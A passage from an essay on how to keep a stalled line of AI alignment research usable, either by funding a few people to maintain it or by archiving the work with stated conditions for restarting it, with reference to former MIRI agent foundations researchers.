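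Upkeep means paying two or three people to keep the subject usable. They would teach newcomers, record failed attempts, and watch for tools from other fields. They could also check whether a machine-made proof settles the question that mattered. The table puts their chance of solving the problem by 2030 at only about 0.3 per cent, so most of their value lies in being ready for a halt, a new idea or a period of AI help. Upkeep also suits serial work, which needs a few people with uninterrupted time more than a large group.

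After leaving MIRI, the agent foundations researchers had something close to this, but with little security. According to the discussion of MIRI's newsletter, a new network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received only a small amount, and individuals were applying separately. One participant thought independence could still be healthier than staying in an organisation that had little hope for the work.

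Archiving stops the salaries. The researchers publish their definitions, proofs and dead ends, and state what would justify starting again. Those conditions should answer the verdict that ended the work:

1. If the claim was false, someone repairs it and other people can check the proof.
2. If the problem seemed intractable, someone finds a construction under assumptions that the critics accept, or AI begins to solve problems of similar difficulty.
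3. If the formalism seemed irrelevant, it correctly predicts how a trained system behaves where simpler explanations fail.
4. If the work was too slow, governments agree on a halt, or forecasts of powerful AI move back by years.

Archiving work takes little effort, but by the time somebody needs it, people may have forgotten that it exists or no longer understand it well enough to use it. Even Polchinski needed a colleague to point him to Romans's paper. Someone also needs to check the conditions from time to time, which takes a few days a year and could be the job of whoever stopped the funding.
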